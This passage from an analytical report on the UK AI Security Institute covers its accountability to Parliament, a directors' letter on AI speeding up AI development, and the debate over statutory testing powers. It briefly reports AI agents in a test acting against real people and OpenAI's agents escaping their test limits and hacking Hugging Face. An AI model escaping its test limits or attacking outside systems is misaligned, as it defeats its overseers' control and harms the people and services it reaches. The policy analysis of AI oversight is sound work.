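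According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee was already worried about this weakness in 2024, after reports that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release despite the promises made at Bletchley. The committee's chair wanted the next government to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if existing regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

Parliament has had some trouble getting access to the institute. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the institute had not confirmed the meeting for almost two months, and had then offered a date during a recess, when members would be away. He wrote that public institutions should not treat Parliament like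 this, and gave the institute eight days to reply.

The reply may have been slow because the government was changing hands that summer and the institute was dealing with the test in which AI agents had acted against real people. But a slow reply to MPs is still a fault in a body that no statute requires to report to them. In Guston's theory of boundary organisations, such a body stays balanced because several groups can hold it to account. UK AISI publishes enough for outside scientists to criticise its work, but it is accountable to politicians mostly through ministers.

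By October people were openly asking whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but thought its position was delicate as calls for regulation grew. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing the next month, called it highly effective but thought it should depend less on testing models before release. They want it to help British testing companies grow, for example by setting requirements that a national accreditation body could certify. They also want it to study how to verify developers' claims and how to identify and trace AI agents.

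Much of this work would not depend on favours from the US government, but it has drawbacks. Certifying testing companies would do little to help a minister learn about a dangerous model before criminals can use it. Certification would also give the institute something valuable to grant or withhold, so companies would have more reason to try to influence it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against turning the institute into a research funder, which it has already partly become through the Alignment Project.

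### The letter of 29 November

The institute's influence was most visible at the end of November. On the 29th its two directors sent Burnham a four-page letter about using AI to build better AI. The prime minister's office published it the next day as correspondence from the AI Security Institute (2026).

Staff explained the problem in the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter. AI agents at the leading companies already write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. More capable AI can do more of this research, which in turn produces more capable AI. If this loop ran without people, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement. Staff noted that progress could slow down or speed up, and that nobody knows how far the automation will go.

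The directors told Burnham that AI was already speeding up development. They wrote that they were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also thought that present safety techniques had serious limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

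If they are right, faster development would leave less time for expert red-teaming and uplift studies, since the institute's full procedure can take several weeks. Testing a model shortly before public release could also come too late, because a company can use the model to help build the next one for months before releasing it.

Burnham read parts of the letter to the MPs and told them it had arrived the day before. In the announcement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". His wording was noticeably firmer than the directors', although he quoted their uncertainty to the committee.

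The episode is good evidence of influence. Two officials put a disturbing judgement in writing and the prime minister asked them to publish it, while their American counterparts were publishing very little. It is weaker evidence of independence, because the letter suited Burnham. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and had taken "considerable advice" before he spoke. A letter telling him that his own policy was inadequate would be stronger evidence of independence.

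### Will ministers legislate?

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. A year later, an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. In a written reply, *AI Security Institute*, the junior minister Clark (2025) fell back on the view that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. That still left no regulator clearly responsible for general models.

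Pressure from Parliament grew in 2026. In a Lords debate on 4 June, a peer called for AI principles to be put into law and cited the view of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that the government's approach is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In a September letter from the House of Commons, the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after what the letter described as OpenAI's agents escaping their test limits and hacking the platform Hugging Face.

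In his October speech, Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary", but did not announce a law on access to models. That month, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

He also compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created the first four factory inspectors because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He argued that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. But the comparison also weakens his case, because the 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, whereas UK AISI relies on being invited.

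The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes the clearest case for legislation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). This is Byrne's committee under its new name, with Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. It praised the institute's "invaluable work" but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents, or settle what happens if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee found ten gaps in British policy, including no legal right to test models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a release.

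The MPs thought that a government that answers to Parliament, not the testers, should decide which risks society should accept. Their position is thus compatible with keeping the institute out of regulation and giving somebody else the power to halt a release.

A British law would face a practical obstacle because, as the committee acknowledged, most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Parliament's reach. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and companies would probably accept that to reach a valuable market. But a company could also release its model later in Britain than elsewhere, and the institute would lose the early access it has now. If the US government again told developers to hold their models back, they would have to choose which government to obey. These are good reasons to pursue an international agreement at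 the same time, but less convincing reasons to have no law at all. A legal right to test models would be better than relying on invitations that companies can withdraw without explanation, even if American officials could sometimes block its use.

Burnham has chosen to start with international talks. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. The institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. At home he offered companies the institute's help with evaluation and asked them to be transparent. The bill he promised to pass covers the cyber defences of essential services, data centres and IT suppliers. The Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools,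 hospitals and councils, but his office did not specify the institute's share.

Burnham told the MPs that the independent experts might work inside the developers' laboratories. Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence one evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would follow the principles. Burnham said that people in the industry, including at Anthropic, had told him that intervention was needed.
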